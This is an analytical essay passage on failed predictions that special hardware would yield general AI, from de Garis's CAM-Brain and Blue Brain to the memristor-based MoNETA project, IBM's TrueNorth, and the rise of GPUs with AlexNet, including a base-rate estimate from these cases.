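Hugo de Garis set a more exact target than Hillis. At ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto, he ran an eight-year project to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He had already evolved small neural networks to control a simulated four-legged creature, but every network he added slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, so he concluded that he needed special hardware.

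The hardware would run a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change state at every tick according to their own state and their neighbours' states. De Garis, in *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), explains how a neural network could grow in such a grid:

1. A string of signals moves along a short trail of cells. When a signal reaches the end, it makes the trail grow longer, turn or split, depending on the signal.
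2. Where two trails of the right kinds collide, they form a synapse.
3. Once growth stops, neural signals travel along the same trails. After a synapse, a signal weakens with distance, so the length of the trail does the job of an adjustable weight.
4. The computer scores how well the network does its task, keeps the growth strings that scored best, and combines and alters them to make the next generation.

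De Garis wrote the rules for the cells by hand. The two-dimensional version needed more than 11,000 rules, and he expected the three-dimensional version to need about 150,000.

The case for special hardware was strong. De Garis calculated that a machine updating 100 billion cells a second could test one network of a million cells in five milliseconds. Testing 100 networks over 100 generations would take about a minute. The best existing machine, from MIT, updated 200 million cells a second and would have needed about seven hours for the same work. For a brain made of 10,000 such networks, or "modules", the faster machine would take about six days and MIT's about eight years.

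But a faster machine still left people to decide what each module should do. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1997), de Garis expected to reach a billion neurons on time, with roughly 100 in each module. That comes to 10 million modules, each with its own function and test of success. In the same announcement, he proposed a national project in which 2,000 engineers would build a brain of 10 million modules between 2000 and 2005. Each engineer would have had to specify about 1,000 modules a year, and the work would have ended four years after his deadline. He hoped evolution would produce systems too complex for anyone to design, but people still had to design the brain that the modules belonged to.

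By 1999 de Garis had reduced his target. In *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, he called a billion neurons the "original aim" and planned to attempt at most 40 million, which would control a robot kitten. He had first expected the machine by the end of 1997, but now expected it in early 1999.

De Garis later moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which received one of the machines, priced at half a million dollars, in the summer of 2000. Broderick (2002) reposted de Garis's account of what happened next in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. The old building had poor air-conditioning, and its power often failed when someone turned the machine on. After a move, the machine worked properly and evolved modules in a few seconds. But Starlab hadn't paid for it in full, so the engineer who had designed it switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001,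 by which time de Garis had seen the machine run for about a month.

This is only his side of a bitter dispute. Even on his account, the machine could hold 64,000 modules of 1,000 neurons each. He describes this as nearly 100 million neurons, but it comes to 64 million, about 6% of the original target. That figure is the machine's capacity, and he doesn't mention a finished brain of any size. The bankruptcy ended the work, but it can't explain why he had already cut the target by 96% in 1999.

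De Garis still believed in the idea in 2002 and was looking for money to build a second machine. He had also started working on quantum computing, which he thought would evaluate every possible network at once.

### Blue Brain

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain project in Lausanne to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain in ten years. He said that if they succeeded, they would send a hologram to speak at the conference.

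Markram's ten-year forecast is a borderline case of a hardware prediction. He used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, a large machine made of fairly ordinary processors, so he was relying on the amount of computing power and not on a new kind of machine. He also presented the project mainly as a way to understand the brain and its diseases. The forecast belongs here because he assumed that computers would soon be big enough and that a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would do what a brain does. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, it was a plan that depended on biological data as much as on computers.

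The team measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons in slices of rat brain, worked out statistical rules for how they connect, and used those rules to fill in connections nobody had measured. A supercomputer then calculated how the voltage along each neuron's branches changed over time. In 2015 the project published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

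The simulated tissue reproduced some patterns of activity seen in experiments, but it had no body and no task to learn. The ten years ended in 2019 without a simulated human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists had already signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme that grew out of Markram's work. He lost his leading role in it the following year. Many of the signatories thought it was too early for a simulation on that scale, because nobody knew enough about how brains work to say which details mattered or to check whether the result was right.

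### Where they failed

| Machine | Hardware | AI that resulted | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Worked, about a year late | Recognised letters and simple shapes | No method for training several layers |
| Fifth Generation | Worked, and met its speed target according to Tärnlund | No conversation or common sense | Theory of intelligence, then ordinary computers |
| Connection Machine | Worked and sold | Text search, but no thinking machine | Software for thinking, then ordinary chips |
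| CAM-Brain Machine | Ran for about a month in Brussels, by de Garis's account | Small evolved networks | Designing the brain, then money |
| Blue Brain | Worked | None; simulated a speck of rat cortex | Biological data and theory |

Most of these projects got through the first of the five links. Even the CAM-Brain Machine seems to have worked once it was properly wired. They usually failed at the last link, where better hardware was supposed to yield general ability. The Fifth Generation's designers thought intelligence was mostly logical inference, Hillis had in mind a search through linked concepts, and de Garis trusted evolution to find the circuits. Each machine was good at the operation its designer had chosen, but that operation turned out to be either a small part of intelligence or one that nobody knew how to use.

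The second problem was competition from ordinary chips, which hurt long projects most. If ordinary computers doubled in performance every two years, they would erase a special machine's 30-fold advantage before a ten-year project was finished. De Garis understood this, and in 2002 he consoled himself that he would have needed a new machine every five years anyway.

### What the projects left behind

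Defenders of these projects say that judging them by their boldest promise misses most of their value. This defense is strongest for the Perceptron. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison Was a Woman* calls the idea that a computer could "see" revolutionary on its own, and today's neural networks still learn by adjusting the strengths of connections. Rosenblatt was right about this method when most of his field thought he was wrong, but he was mistaken about needing special hardware for it. The method eventually succeeded as software, as it had earlier on the IBM 704.

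The Fifth Generation's defenders credit it with training people as well as developing technology. The New York Times said the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the number of young engineers employed at around 100. That is over $4 million per engineer if the project trained only those 100, and about $400,000 if it trained 1,000. The research was also public. Ewing Lusk, who helped host the visit to Argonne, said that all the results were in the journals, and in 1992 the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone.

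The Connection Machine's users learned to write programs for thousands of processors at once, a skill still needed in supercomputing, and Blue Brain produced data and simulation tools for neuroscientists. A funder might reasonably decide that these benefits were worth the money. But to show that the projects were good investments, a defender would have to compare the benefits with what the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere. The benefits also don't make the predictions correct, since nobody had predicted that parallel inference machines would lead to better-trained engineers.

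### A base rate from five cases

A base rate is how often predictions of the same kind have come true. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a simple way to estimate one from a few cases. It begins by treating every possible success rate p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. If the true rate is p, the chance that five independent predictions all fail is (1 − p)^5. Weighting each value of p by that chance and taking the average gives

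∫ p(1 − p)^5 dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^5 dp = 1/42 ÷ 1/6 = 1/7,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In general, after s successes in n cases, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). None of the five machines produced the AI that people had predicted from it, so the estimate for the next prediction of this kind is 1/7, or about 14%.

Five cases are too few to give a precise figure. The same calculation leaves a 5% chance that the true success rate is above 39%. The rule also starts from a generous assumption, giving every prediction a 50% chance before any cases are counted. A forecaster who started at 10%, as confidently as if that estimate rested on ten earlier cases, would end up at 1/15, or about 7%.

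The five failures were also not independent, because in every project nobody knew how to get from a fast machine to general intelligence. Someone who counted them as a single failure would estimate the next project's chance of success at 1/3. That isn't reassuring, because the next project will do no better if the shared cause remains, though it may do much better if somebody has removed it.

A more basic problem is that until someone builds AGI, every prediction of it whose date has passed will count as a failure. The estimate then depends only on how many failures someone has collected. Five failures give 14%, 20 give about 5% and 100 give about 1%. Finding more failed predictions in the archives would lower the estimate without adding any new information about hardware.

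### How the choice of cases distorts the result

One way to avoid this is to count a prediction as a success if the machine delivered the AI ability its makers promised, such as understanding speech. Successes are then possible, but choosing cases by their fame biases the selection toward failures. These five are well known largely because the promises were grand and the results disappointing. When a machine does what its makers said it would, people soon treat it as ordinary equipment and forget the prediction.

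Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of all such predictions succeed, and that writers remember 20% of the failures but only 5% of the successes. Out of 1,000 predictions, they will remember 180 failures and 5 successes, a success rate of under 3%. Five cases picked at random from the remembered ones would all be failures 87% of the time. Five picked at random from all 1,000 predictions would all be failures 59% of the time. So we should expect to find five famous failures whether the true rate is 3% or 10%.

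Fame can also bias the list the other way, toward success. Many machines probably never worked at all, or lost their funding before anyone outside the laboratory heard of them, and the list omits these failures. This matters most for the early links in the chain. If all five of these devices count as having worked, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 6/7 chance of working. The true figure is almost certainly lower, because a project usually has to produce a machine before it becomes famous.

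Hindsight affects how people score predictions as well as which ones they select, because people who know the outcome tend to remember the version of a promise that failed most clearly. Rosenblatt complained that the popular press had handled the first announcement of the Perceptron with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The newspaper version was a ridiculous failure, while his own 1958 article contains a mix of modest successes and open questions. The Fifth Generation project also looks worse when judged as a promise of thinking machines than as a plan for parallel inference.

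They also tend to think the failure was obvious all along, which they can check only against what people wrote before the outcome. Two of these cases had real warnings. The Fifth Generation's neglect of common sense was visible in 1983. De Garis wrote in 1996 that reaching a billion neurons by 2001 would probably take a machine built from nanoscale electronics, which didn't yet exist. It is harder to find an early sign that the Connection Machine would end up mainly in scientific computing.

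A fair sample of predictions would need rules set before anyone looks at the results. A researcher could, for example, collect every public statement from 1955 to 2015 that a named machine or device would produce a stated kind of AI by a given date. The researcher would have to search grant announcements, conference proceedings and newspapers in full for chosen years, so that forgotten projects had the same chance of inclusion as famous ones. One group would copy out the exact wording without knowing the outcomes, and another would score separately whether the device worked, whether it met its specification and whether the promised AI followed.

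The sample would also need a comparison group of predictions that didn't rely on special hardware. Those have a poor record too, going back to the 1956 workshop. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky, by then a leading advocate of clever programs over neural networks, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he denied saying it. If predictions about software failed just as often over the same decades, the five machines are evidence that AI was harder than people thought, but give no special reason to distrust predictions about hardware.

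## The memristor brain of 2010, checked line by line

The 2010 magazine article by Massimiliano Versace and Ben Chandler contains many claims specific enough to check, and because its exact words survive, hindsight is less likely to distort the results. Versace was a senior research scientist at Boston University, and Chandler was a doctoral student there. Their group was writing MoNETA (Modular Neural Exploring Traveling Agent), a software model of how a mammal's brain perceives, decides and moves. HP Labs was designing a chip to run it, with memristors as the synapses. DARPA, the US military research agency, funded the work through SyNAPSE, a programme it began in 2008.

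Versace and Chandler admitted that researchers had often promised thinking machines and failed to deliver them. They said memristors made this attempt different. *How DARPA Is Making a Machine Mind out of Memristors* (Popular Science, 2010) agreed that there was reason for optimism.

### Why the memory had to move

Processors normally avoid most trips to main memory by keeping recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. Versace and Chandler argued that caching fails for a simulated brain. The program has to work through billions of synapses for every millisecond of brain activity, so a useful cache would have to be as big as main memory.

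The trips take energy as well as time. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire is roughly proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Shortening a 5-centimetre trip to a twentieth of a millimetre would therefore cut the transport energy about 1,000-fold, while a biological synapse avoids the trip.

HP's planned chip would have hundreds of simple silicon cores, each with its own bank of millions of memristors. A few flexible cores would act as neurons. The rest would work like small GPUs, multiplying and adding long lists of numbers to do the job of dendrites, the branches that carry signals into a neuron.

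In this design the memristors hold the numbers and the silicon core beside them does the arithmetic, so the chip would still have had separate memory and processing, only much closer together. In *IEEE Computer*, a post on his website, Versace later praised the platform's "all-digital hardware foundation" for reducing manufacturing risk. The argument supports any memory that is dense, close to the processor and uses little power, whether or not it uses memristors.

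It also doesn't address low voltage, one of the article's own explanations for the brain's efficiency. Brains work at around 100 millivolts, while silicon circuits need close to 1 volt. The energy per signal scales with the square of the voltage, so silicon needs about 100 times as much, and a chip with silicon cores keeps most of that disadvantage.

### The price of doing without memristors

Versace and Chandler granted that conventional hardware could do the job inefficiently, by which they meant a massive cluster of GPUs with the power needs of "a midwestern college town". A box in the article gives figures for estimating those power needs.

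A machine on the scale of the human cortex would need 10,000 of the planned chips, with a total of 10^10 artificial neurons and 10^14 synapses. It would draw 1 kilowatt, while the brain draws 20 watts. The caption gives the hardware's efficiency as one-hundredth of the brain's, but 1,000 watts is only 50 times 20 watts, so the correct figure is one-fiftieth. The power figures per square centimetre, 100 milliwatts for the chip and 2 for the brain, give the same ratio. The error made the chip look less efficient than its own specification, so it wasn't an attempt to oversell the chip.

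The main text is harder to reconcile with the box. It confidently predicts that memristors would allow an AI with roughly the size and power needs of a mammal's brain, but a 50-fold gap in power doesn't support that. The promise of a mammal-like intelligence in a shoebox is more plausible for a small animal. A rat has 21 million neurons by the article's count, so its brain would take about 21 chips and 2 watts.

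The same caption describes the planned hardware as 2,000 times as power-efficient as the best supercomputers of 2010. At that ratio, a supercomputer doing the work of the 1-kilowatt machine would draw 2 megawatts. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $200 an hour, or about $1.8 million a year, compared with 10 cents an hour for the memristor machine.

Two megawatts is far too much power for a robot that has to carry its brain. But a government laboratory could easily pay $1.8 million a year to run the world's first AGI, if anybody knew how to program one. So the claim that real AI can't run on traditional hardware rests on cost and size, at least by the paper's own figures.

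Versace and Chandler expected the chip to use 100 to 1,000 times less power than a Fermi, Nvidia's GPU generation at the time. Ordinary chips that doubled their efficiency every two years would close that gap in 13 to 20 years.

### The scorecard

The table scores the article's checkable claims. An "animat" is an artificial animal, either simulated or robotic.

| Claim in December 2010 | Due | Result |
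|---|---|---|
| Researchers will work with thousands of candidate animats at once | Mid-2011 | No published sign of it |
| MoNETA will learn to solve a water maze without explicit programming | No date | Partly met, in simulation |
| Powerful brain-like systems will run on cheap, widely available hardware | December 2015 | False as meant, arguably true as worded |
| The chip will use 100 to 1,000 times less power than a Fermi GPU for a comparable function | On completion | Untested, because HP never released the chip |
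| MoNETA will get its first major job in military scout vehicles | On completion | Did not happen |
| The growth in computing power from 1997 to 2007 brought AI no closer | Already past | Wrong |
| Conventional computers will gain little more power unless they become more parallel and keep data closer to the processor | No date | Largely right, but GPUs supplied much of the parallelism |
| Shrinking transistors will become increasingly unreliable | 2018 | Wrong about the consequence: conventional designs kept working |
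| Memristor memory will reach a quadrillion bits per square centimetre | About 2030 | Still open |

The five-year claim is the best known and the hardest to score. It doesn't mention memristors, and Versace and Chandler said they weren't sure how brain-like the systems would be. In 2012 a neural network trained on two Fermi GPUs won a leading image-recognition contest. If "brainlike" includes such networks, the forecast came true three years early. But it came true on what the article calls "fundamentally dumb hardware", so it doesn't support their argument.

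Their claim about computing power rested partly on DARPA's races for driverless cars. A Stanford car crossed 212 kilometres of desert in 2005, but in a mock city in 2007 some cars couldn't cope with a rock the size of a breadbox, and almost half the teams were out within hours. The article doesn't mention that the other six of the eleven finalists completed the course. In the first race, in 2004, no vehicle had got further than about 12 kilometres. Going from there to city traffic in under four years is substantial progress, though it falls far short of general intelligence.

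General intelligence may also have failed to appear by 2007 because researchers hadn't yet found good ways to use the extra computing power. The 2012 result supports this explanation.

### MoNETA in the water

The Morris water maze is a standard test of spatial memory. An experimenter puts a rat into a round pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. The rat dislikes swimming, so it searches until it finds the platform. After about ten trials it takes a nearly direct path from wherever it starts.

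In July 2011, Gorchetchnikov, Leveille and colleagues (2011), in *MoNETA*, described a program for a simulated version of this pool. It worked in four stages:

1. Two drives push the animat to act. The urge to leave the water lasts until it is fully on the platform. Curiosity never stops, but places it has explored recently attract it less.
2. Possible goals compete, and the strongest wins. A platform the animat remembers beats an unexplored corner as long as it wants to get out of the water.
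3. A planning system finds a direction to the goal and turns it into a steering command.
4. As the animat moves, it builds a map of obstacles and goals from its sense of touch. The team planned to add vision later.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence*, a university magazine article by Humphries from autumn 2011, describes an on-screen demonstration of the program. Its designers had given it motives instead of an instruction to find the platform. The difference is real but small, because the built-in urge comes close to telling the animat what is good for it, which Versace and Chandler had hoped to avoid. Rats are born with such urges too. The Boston and HP teams later reported that the model reproduced some key results from experiments on rats, and that they had used their software to control robots.

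The whole model had 75,301 neurons and 1,362,705 synapses. It had about one neuron for every 280 in a rat, and each had 18 synapses on average, whereas a rat neuron can have 8,000. At 16 bytes per synapse, all the connections would fit into 22 megabytes, a small part of an ordinary laptop's memory in 2011, so a model of this size did not need a memristor chip.

Researchers had also solved the maze long before. In 1997 Foster, Morris and Dayan, in *Hippocampal Model of Rat Spatial Abilities Using Temporal Difference Learning*, presented a simulated rat that learned about as fast as real ones. Richard Morris, the second author, had invented the maze. Their program learns a value V for each position in the pool. After each move from position p to position p′, it calculates an error:

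δ = r + 0.99 V(p′) − V(p).

The reward r is 1 if the move reaches the platform and 0 otherwise, and the program keeps the value of the platform itself at 0. If δ is positive, the program raises V(p) and becomes more likely to choose the same direction there again. Once the rat has learned to swim straight to the platform, a position one step away is worth 1, a position two steps away 0.99, and one three steps away about 0.98. The rat finds the platform by swimming towards higher values.

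This method can't handle a platform that moves every day, because the values already learned lead to the platform's previous location. Foster and colleagues had the program also learn coordinates for the pool, so that it could store the platform's last position and head straight there. The program could then learn a new location in a single trial, as the rats did.

MoNETA was more ambitious in that it had to make a map from what it touched, while the 1997 program received its position from simulated "place cells", neurons that fire at particular locations. But passing the maze couldn't show that memristors or a new architecture were necessary, because a program on an ordinary 1990s computer had already passed it. Versace and Chandler called success in the maze only "an important first step".

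### HP's missing memristors

The physicist Stanley Williams led HP's memristor research. Two years before the MoNETA article, a piece on that work in IEEE Spectrum (2008) predicted that memristors would eventually change circuit design as radically as transistors had, but gave no date. In August 2010, HP announced a partnership with the South Korean memory maker Hynix. According to Communications of the ACM's *Memristors*, the companies expected to sell memory chips in about three years that would be ten times as fast and ten times as energy-efficient as flash memory.

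They missed that date. In June 2016, The Register's comment piece *Never-never chip tech Memristor shuffles closer to death row* reported that Hynix had still not produced affordable, reliable chips. It added that the chips would be cheap only if somebody made them in huge numbers. But HP's successor in this business, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), might be the only customer, while rival computer makers bought a competing memory from Intel and Micron.

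HPE had meanwhile planned a new kind of computer, The Machine, around a vast shared memory. The prototype it showed in May 2017 had 160 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Scientific American's *HPE Debuts Its Next-Gen Computer* explained that nobody had worked out how to make large numbers of memristors reliable enough for commercial electronics. HPE still intended to test them in a later phase.

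Laboratories did make progress. In May 2015, seven months before the five-year forecast ran out, Dmitri Strukov and colleagues reported a small neural network made from memristors. Strukov said in MIT Technology Review's *A better way to build brain inspired chips* that nobody had previously built a neural-network chip from memristors alone. According to Science News' *Resistors that remember help circuits learn*, the network had 24 crisscrossing wires with a memristor at each crossing, and it classified images of 3 by 3 pixels as one of three letters. Two sets of wires totalling 24 can cross at most 144 times, so the network had at most 144 memristors, while the goal in the MoNETA article was 10 billion synapses per square centimetre.

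HP's researchers also continued to work on memristors. IEEE Spectrum's *Memristor first single device to act like a neuron* describes a device that produces bursts of spikes and other activity patterns seen in neurons. Suhas Kumar of HP's laboratory made it with Williams and a Stanford student.

Most of the machines in the previous section worked but didn't lead to general intelligence. The memristor chip failed much earlier, at volume manufacture, so nobody has found out whether MoNETA would have become intelligent on the hardware its designers wanted. HP's failure is weak evidence on that question but much better evidence against the timetable.

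### The software moves to GPUs

HP had written a kind of operating system, Cog Ex Machina, to connect the brain models to the chip. In Versace's account, Greg Snider, who built it, explained that the system hid the details of the hardware so that researchers could keep building models as the technology changed. This was sensible engineering, and it also meant that the programs didn't depend on memristors.

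In April 2016 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) released the software free to the public as the Cognitive Computing Toolkit. HPE's *HPE Cognitive Computing Toolkit* says that users need a fairly recent Nvidia GPU, and its draft programming guide still calls the software Cog. insideHPC's *HPE Cognitive Computing Toolkit* (2016) carried a description of GPUs as "inexpensive chips designed for video game applications". That fits the forecast of cheap and widely available hardware quite well.

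Chandler had moved to HP's laboratory by that month, when he presented *A Platform for Accelerating Machine Learning Applications* (2016). In *GPU-accelerated vision modeling with the HPE cognitive computing toolkit* (2017), he recommended the toolkit for modelling vision and for deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). With it, researchers could get the speed of a GPU without writing GPU code themselves. Versace co-founded the AI company Neurala and ran it for years. In December 2025 he announced on his website that he was joining the chip maker Analog Devices.

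### IBM's cat and TrueNorth

History of Information's *The SyNAPSE Neuromorphic Machine Technology Project Begins* lists IBM and HRL Laboratories alongside HP as the first organisations DARPA funded for the project. IBM's team, led by Dharmendra Modha, became famous in November 2009 for a simulation of about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. It ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, or about 14 bytes per synapse. IBM said the simulation exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, but many news reports said IBM had simulated a cat's brain.

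Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain project also used IBM computers, called the claim a hoax in an angry open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. He objected that IBM had reduced each neuron to a point, leaving out its branches and most of its chemistry, and that anyone with a big enough computer could connect a billion points.

Markram was right that IBM had not simulated a cat's brain. Modha's team had matched the number of neurons and synapses, and had made clear in their technical paper that the neurons were simplified. But by requiring much more biological detail, Markram assumed that the detail matters for intelligence, which nobody had shown. A better objection is that IBM's simulation of a billion neurons had no task and did nothing that a cat does. MoNETA had only 75,301 neurons but could look for a platform.

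IBM went on to build a chip, TrueNorth, which it presented in August 2014. It had a million neurons, 256 million synapses and 5.4 billion transistors. The chip covered about 4.3 square centimetres and used about 70 milliwatts in operation, so it can be compared with the goals in the MoNETA article:

| Per square centimetre | Goal | TrueNorth |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 million | About 230,000 |
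| Synapses | 10 billion | About 60 million |
| Power | 100 milliwatts | About 16 milliwatts |

TrueNorth used less than a sixth of the power allowed, but it had under 1% of the synapses. It contained no memristors. IBM instead kept small banks of ordinary transistor memory next to the circuits that used them, which is the arrangement the argument about data movement actually supports. The chip had about 21 transistors per synapse, counting those in its other circuits, which shows why denser memory was attractive.

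So SyNAPSE produced a brain-like chip within five years of the forecast, though it wasn't cheap or widely available. Versace and Chandler wanted a machine that would learn throughout its life, but TrueNorth couldn't learn. Programmers trained a network on ordinary computers and then copied it onto the chip. Although IBM supplied TrueNorth systems to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the US Air Force, TrueNorth remained a research chip. Modha's group turned to conventional neural networks for its next major chip, NorthPole (2023).

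### What people could have known at the time

Some readers saw the main problem within days. One commenter on Slashdot's *A Mind Made From Memristors* wrote that the technology solved the wrong problem. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, the commenter argued, a brain's material isn't important, and the hard part is finding out how its neurons should connect. Biology grows those connections from a small genome and a lot of experience, and nobody knew how to copy that process.

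The appeal to the Church–Turing thesis is too hasty, because the thesis doesn't cover speed or power use, which the chip was meant to improve. The point about connections was right, and Versace and Chandler granted much of it when they named the lack of a unified theory of the brain as the most important obstacle. They proposed trying thousands of variations and keeping the best, much as de Garis had planned for his evolved modules.

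Another reader complained that inventors always promise applications in about five years, which is a reasonable ground for suspicion but applies equally to inventions that succeed. A technical comment from July 2009, under Slashdot's *Memristor Minds, the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, was more useful. Its writer noted that six transistors with a constant power supply can do what a digital memristor does, and that memristors wore out quickly and responded slowly. TrueNorth later confirmed the point about transistors.

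Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, also warned about manufacturing. He told Communications of the ACM in early 2011 that people should be "very suspicious" of anyone who promotes a memory technology before building a large memory chip. He said that making one device in a laboratory is entirely different from making it cheaply, reliably and in volume. Rattner had an interest in the outcome because Intel was working on a rival kind of memory, but his objection was sound, and events over the next six years confirmed it.

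Leon Chua had even less reason to play down memristors, since he had predicted their existence in 1971. He told the same magazine that they would be the way to design intelligent machines, but "in the next 50 years, not the next 10". The article also described a Rice University prototype that could survive about 10,000 write-erase cycles. If such a device imitated a synapse that changed once a second, it would wear out in less than three hours. Williams said that HP's version could be rewritten more often than flash memory, though his evidence came from laboratory experiments.

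A careful reader in 2010 therefore had good grounds to doubt the five-year date, and could have seen from the 1997 maze model that the chosen test was too easy. It was much harder to foresee how well GPUs would do. One clue was in the article, where Versace and Chandler describe the GPU as an inexpensive chip built for the kind of linear algebra that their artificial dendrites would need.

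## Graphics processors and the AI systems that run on them

The GPU has helped AI more than any other hardware change since the 1950s, although it was designed for video games. In a typical layer of a neural network, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. For the whole layer, this is the same as multiplying a matrix, or grid, of weights by a list of inputs. The neurons in a layer don't depend on each other's results, so a chip with hundreds of simple arithmetic units can work on hundreds of neurons at once, much as it would work on hundreds of pixels in a game.

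A conventional processor has a few powerful cores and uses much of its chip area for caches and control circuits, whereas a GPU uses most of its area for arithmetic. The GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240 cores.

GPUs still keep memory and arithmetic apart, so the delay that Versace and Chandler complained about could slow them severely, but training avoids most of it by processing many examples at a time. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 neurons has 45 million weights, which fill 180 megabytes at 4 bytes each. A card that reads 100 gigabytes a second needs 1.8 milliseconds to fetch them. The arithmetic for one example takes about 90 million FLOP, or 0.09 milliseconds at 10^12 FLOP/s, so the card would spend 95% of its time waiting for the weights. With 192 examples, it can ideally fetch each weight once and use it 192 times. The arithmetic then takes 17 milliseconds,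 so the 1.8 milliseconds of fetching adds little delay.

A company that answers thousands of users at once can group their requests in the same way. The case for putting memory right beside the processor is strongest for a robot with a single stream of experience, because it has no other requests to group.

### From weeks to a day

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much a GTX 280 graphics card sped up the training of deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Copying data between the card and the computer's main memory could take far longer than the arithmetic, so they kept all the weights on the card and sent the examples over in large chunks. A four-layer network with about 100 million weights took around a day to train instead of several weeks. The earlier networks they listed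 for comparison had fewer than 4 million weights each.

The table gives their times for a single layer to process a million examples.

| Inputs × neurons | Dual-core processor | GPU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13-fold |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16-fold |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68-fold |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73-fold |

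Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speedups to the GPU's efficiency with big matrices, but their timings suggest that most of the increase from 16-fold to 68-fold came from the ordinary processor slowing down disproportionately on a large network. The third network had about nine times as many weights as the second. The GPU took 7.5 times as long on it, while the ordinary processor took 31 times as long, even with the faster of two well-tuned mathematical libraries.

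The gain also depended on the learning method. In sparse coding, the program describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, chosen here from 1,024. When about 10% of the blocks were active, the GPU was 15 times as fast as the dual-core processor. When only 3% were active, it was 5 times as fast, because the dual-core processor's program skipped most of the idle blocks and the GPU's program saved much less. Designers of neuromorphic chips hope to save energy by skipping idle parts of a computation, which GPUs do poorly.

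### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, later known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights. Training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. These cards belonged to the Fermi generation, which the MoNETA article had used as its measure of wasteful hardware.

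The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct category wasn't among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry was wrong 15.3% of the time and the runner-up 26.2%. The winner averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network was still wrong only about 18% of the time.

Convolutional neural networks ran on GPUs before AlexNet. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* lists work from 2006, 2009, 2010 and 2011. AlexNet also needed more than GPUs. Its two GTX 580s would not have been enough to win the ImageNet competition with only a few thousand training photographs. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* describes neural networks, the ImageNet photographs and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, as niche developments that each needed the others.

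The price of GPUs mattered as much as their speed. DiMarco (2023) recalls that the first Nvidia purchase by Toronto's computer science department, in 2009, was a server card that cost many thousands of dollars, so the department couldn't buy many. CUDA also ran on gaming cards, and the department bought several of those so that researchers wouldn't have to queue for the expensive ones. Gamers had already paid for the volume production of GPUs, a stage HP's memristors never reached.

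### The same experiment on two kinds of machine

AlexNet's win doesn't show how much the chip contributed, because its rivals used different methods as well as different hardware. Two other experiments come closer to a controlled comparison.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to detect faces without being told which pictures contained them. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights to compress each picture and then reconstruct it. Training took three days on 1,000 of Google's machines, which had 16,000 ordinary processor cores in total.

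They then showed the network 37,000 test pictures and looked for the single neuron whose activity best separated faces from everything else. That neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When they removed the pictures with detectable faces from the training set, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from seeing them.

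*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Stanford and Nvidia team repeated Google's experiment on GPUs. The team used three servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards, joined by a very fast network. In a couple of days they trained a nine-layer neural network with 1.8 billion weights, and its best neuron for detecting faces scored 88.2%. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how chips shape research, lists their equipment as two processor cores and four GPUs, but the three servers had 24 cores and 12 GPUs in total, still a very small system compared with Google's.

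The Register (2013), citing Wired, reported that Google's system cost around $1 million and the GPU system $20,000. It applied the $20,000 figure to the full Stanford cluster of 16 servers, which looks too low because the cluster's 64 cards alone would have cost $32,000 at about $500 each. The figure fits the three-server system better. If it covered that system, the GPUs cut the cost about 50-fold.

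The second network used much the same method as the first. It had the same arrangement of layers and learned from the same kind of pictures, but it learned one layer at a time and was nearly twice as large. Coates and colleagues also had to alter the connections slightly to suit the cards. Their first program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the neurons into blocks, so that all the neurons in a block took input from the same patch of the image. This turned scattered calculations into compact matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion FLOP/s.

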